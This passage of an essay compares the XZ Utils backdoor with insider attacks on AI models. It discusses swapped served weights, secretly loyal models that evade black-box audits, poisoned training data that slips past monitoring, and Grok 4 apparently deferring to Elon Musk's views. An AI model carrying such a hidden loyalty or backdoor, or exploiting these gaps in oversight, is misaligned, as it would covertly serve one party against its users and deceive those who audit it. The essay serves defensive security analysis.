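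Timing is a harder problem. The 5.6.1 archive is the same today as when Jia Tan signed it, so a check in 2026 can still show what Debian imported in 2024. A served model can change within the hour, or differ between two users at the same moment, so a check covers only the servers and period examined. If an insider put altered weights on the servers for a week and then restored the originals, outsiders' only evidence would be any answers they had saved. Any other evidence would be in the company's own records, which the insider might be able to edit.

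Frequent updates can also hinder an attacker. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post by Banerjee, observes that frontier models are "never really done training", since developers keep updating them after release. An ordinary update would overwrite the altered weights, so an insider who wanted a lasting effect would have to repeat the swap and risk discovery each time.

### Reading a difference

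Checking released files is easier with model weights than it was with XZ. Someone who compared an XZ archive with its repository had to sort through dozens of generated files. A model has few files, and the developer can record the hash of each one after conversion. If a server later loads weights with a different hash under the same version name, the only innocent explanation is that somebody forgot to update the record.

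People sometimes forget to update a published hash when they change a file. *BadNets* reports that the public file of a model called Network in Network matched neither of the two hashes its author had published over time. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the model but not the hash. If a company tolerated such mismatches, its staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

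A mismatch between the XZ Utils release archive and its repository would have been much more informative than a mismatch between two sets of model weights. The person who found it could have read the 27 added lines and seen that they passed a file to a shell. Weights are long lists of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from reading them what a change does.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether AI models could detect a backdoor by examining only a model's weights. The researchers gave them pairs of adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves. One adapter was ordinary, and the other had a backdoor that responded to a trigger word by making the model insert malicious links or refuse all help. OpenAI's Astra picked the right adapter in 13 of 32 attempts at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, while guessing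 would average 16. It did not identify the trigger word or what the backdoor did in any of the 64 attempts.

This may not last, since the researchers mention recent reports of AI agents completing comparable audits, either on much smaller networks or with programming tools. Compiled code already seems easier for these systems. GPT5 recognised the backdoored liblzma as malicious in a test by Udeshi and colleagues.

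For now, a match between the evaluated and served weights shows only that people are using the model that evaluators tested. The Coalition for Secure AI makes a similar distinction between claims that a file is unchanged and claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A developer can sign both kinds of claim. A customer needs both, because an evaluation may describe a different model if the match hasn't been shown, and a match is little help if the model hasn't been evaluated well.

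### Two maintainers and a large company

Jia Tan had to win the trust of only one overworked volunteer. At a large AI developer, many people handle a model between training and release, and the systems they use keep logs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each deployment, that an independent person check the deployed model against the authorised checkpoint, and that the logs record who approved the deployment and which tests the model had passed. XZ Utils had no such rules and, with two maintainers, could hardly have enforced them.

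Employees also have more to lose than an anonymous contributor. Lins and colleagues note that an employer knows who its staff are and can take them to court, whereas nobody has identified Jia Tan. But they consider this protection rather weak, because an attacker will act so as to keep plausible deniability. An employee who puts the wrong file on a server, for example, can easily explain it as a mistake.

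It is unclear how well the companies' controls work in practice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. Informed guesses from people outside the companies differ on how easily someone could replace a model. Davidson suspects that frontier companies do not reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely deployed model, while Banerjee judges in *Secretly Loyal AIs* (October 2025) that replacing a company's main internal model would be quite difficult and would probably be noticed.

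Adding staff protects least against senior leaders, who, according to Banerjee and Aarne, can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A rule that two people must approve a deployment does little if one of them can fire the other.

### Corrupting the evaluated checkpoint instead

An insider who can change the weights on the servers may also be able to change the checkpoint before evaluators receive it. A match between the two would then only confirm that users were getting the corrupted model.

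*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports this objection. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour a particular person or group under specific conditions, then tested whether auditors could detect the loyalty by questioning the models, with five levels of help. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model favoured, but still usually missed the loyalty. An insider with such a model might therefore see no need for a swap.

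Even so, an insider who corrupts the official checkpoint faces more obstacles than one who swaps the weights. The poisoned data has to get past any monitoring the company does, and Lamerton and Roger could reliably identify the poisoned examples by monitoring the training data. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that if the insider acts partway through training, the later stages may also remove the loyalty. Weights that somebody trains separately and loads straight onto the servers avoid these obstacles, because neither the data monitoring nor the evaluation covers them. Davidson concludes that a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated attack on the training data.

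His note describes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, companies audit the trained model but don't reliably prevent swaps, and he suspects this is where they are now. Plan B adds that prevention, and Plan A also records all the training data in a form that nobody can secretly alter. He considers the risk highest under Plan C, and writes that better machine-learning techniques can't help there because the problem is purely one of information security. On this reasoning, a company has to prevent swaps before its audits and data records can protect anyone.

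Preventing swaps would still leave the harder problem of poisoned training data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main route to a compromised model. They are less optimistic than Lamerton and Roger about detecting it. They cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Outsiders can also plant poisoned text on public websites and wait for developers to collect it. Comparing weights doesn't help against this attack, because the attacker never needs access to the servers. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to insert a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion parameters.

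Debian and OpenWrt developers similarly debated whether building from Git would merely move the attack into visible commits. In the AI case, the insider would have to put the trigger in a checkpoint that evaluators have tested and that the developer can keep. If someone invents a better test next year, they can run it on that checkpoint, which they couldn't do with weights that the insider deleted after a week on the servers.

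### Waiting for users to notice

Freund noticed the XZ backdoor because it made logins slower, but a swapped model need not be slower than the original. A model with the same number of weights in the same arrangement does the same calculations whatever the values of the weights, so it takes about as long to produce each word, and any symptoms would have to appear in its answers.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 users found that Grok 4, xAI's model, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The case shows that ordinary use can reveal a bias towards one person. But this bias appeared on topics that many people ask about, and anyone could repeat the questions. If a model favoured someone only in its work for one government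 department, the public would not see the biased answers.

The department's own staff would have a better chance of noticing a targeted swap, but a model's answers vary from one request to the next, and people complain even about models that haven't changed. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may show up only across many interactions. Anthropic needed weeks to trace its server faults in 2025, even though those faults affected far more people than a targeted swap would and nobody was trying to hide them.

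A more active approach is to give the same work to models from several companies and look for disagreements. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this should work because one person is unlikely to have compromised every company. A customer could do it without access to anyone's weights. But it requires rival models of similar ability, and according to the post, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest. Models also disagree for reasons other than tampering, so the customer would have to work out which disagreements mattered.

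Even a customer who found a suspicious answer could not trace its cause as Freund did. The customer could only report the answer to the developer, whose staff would have to check which weights had produced it.
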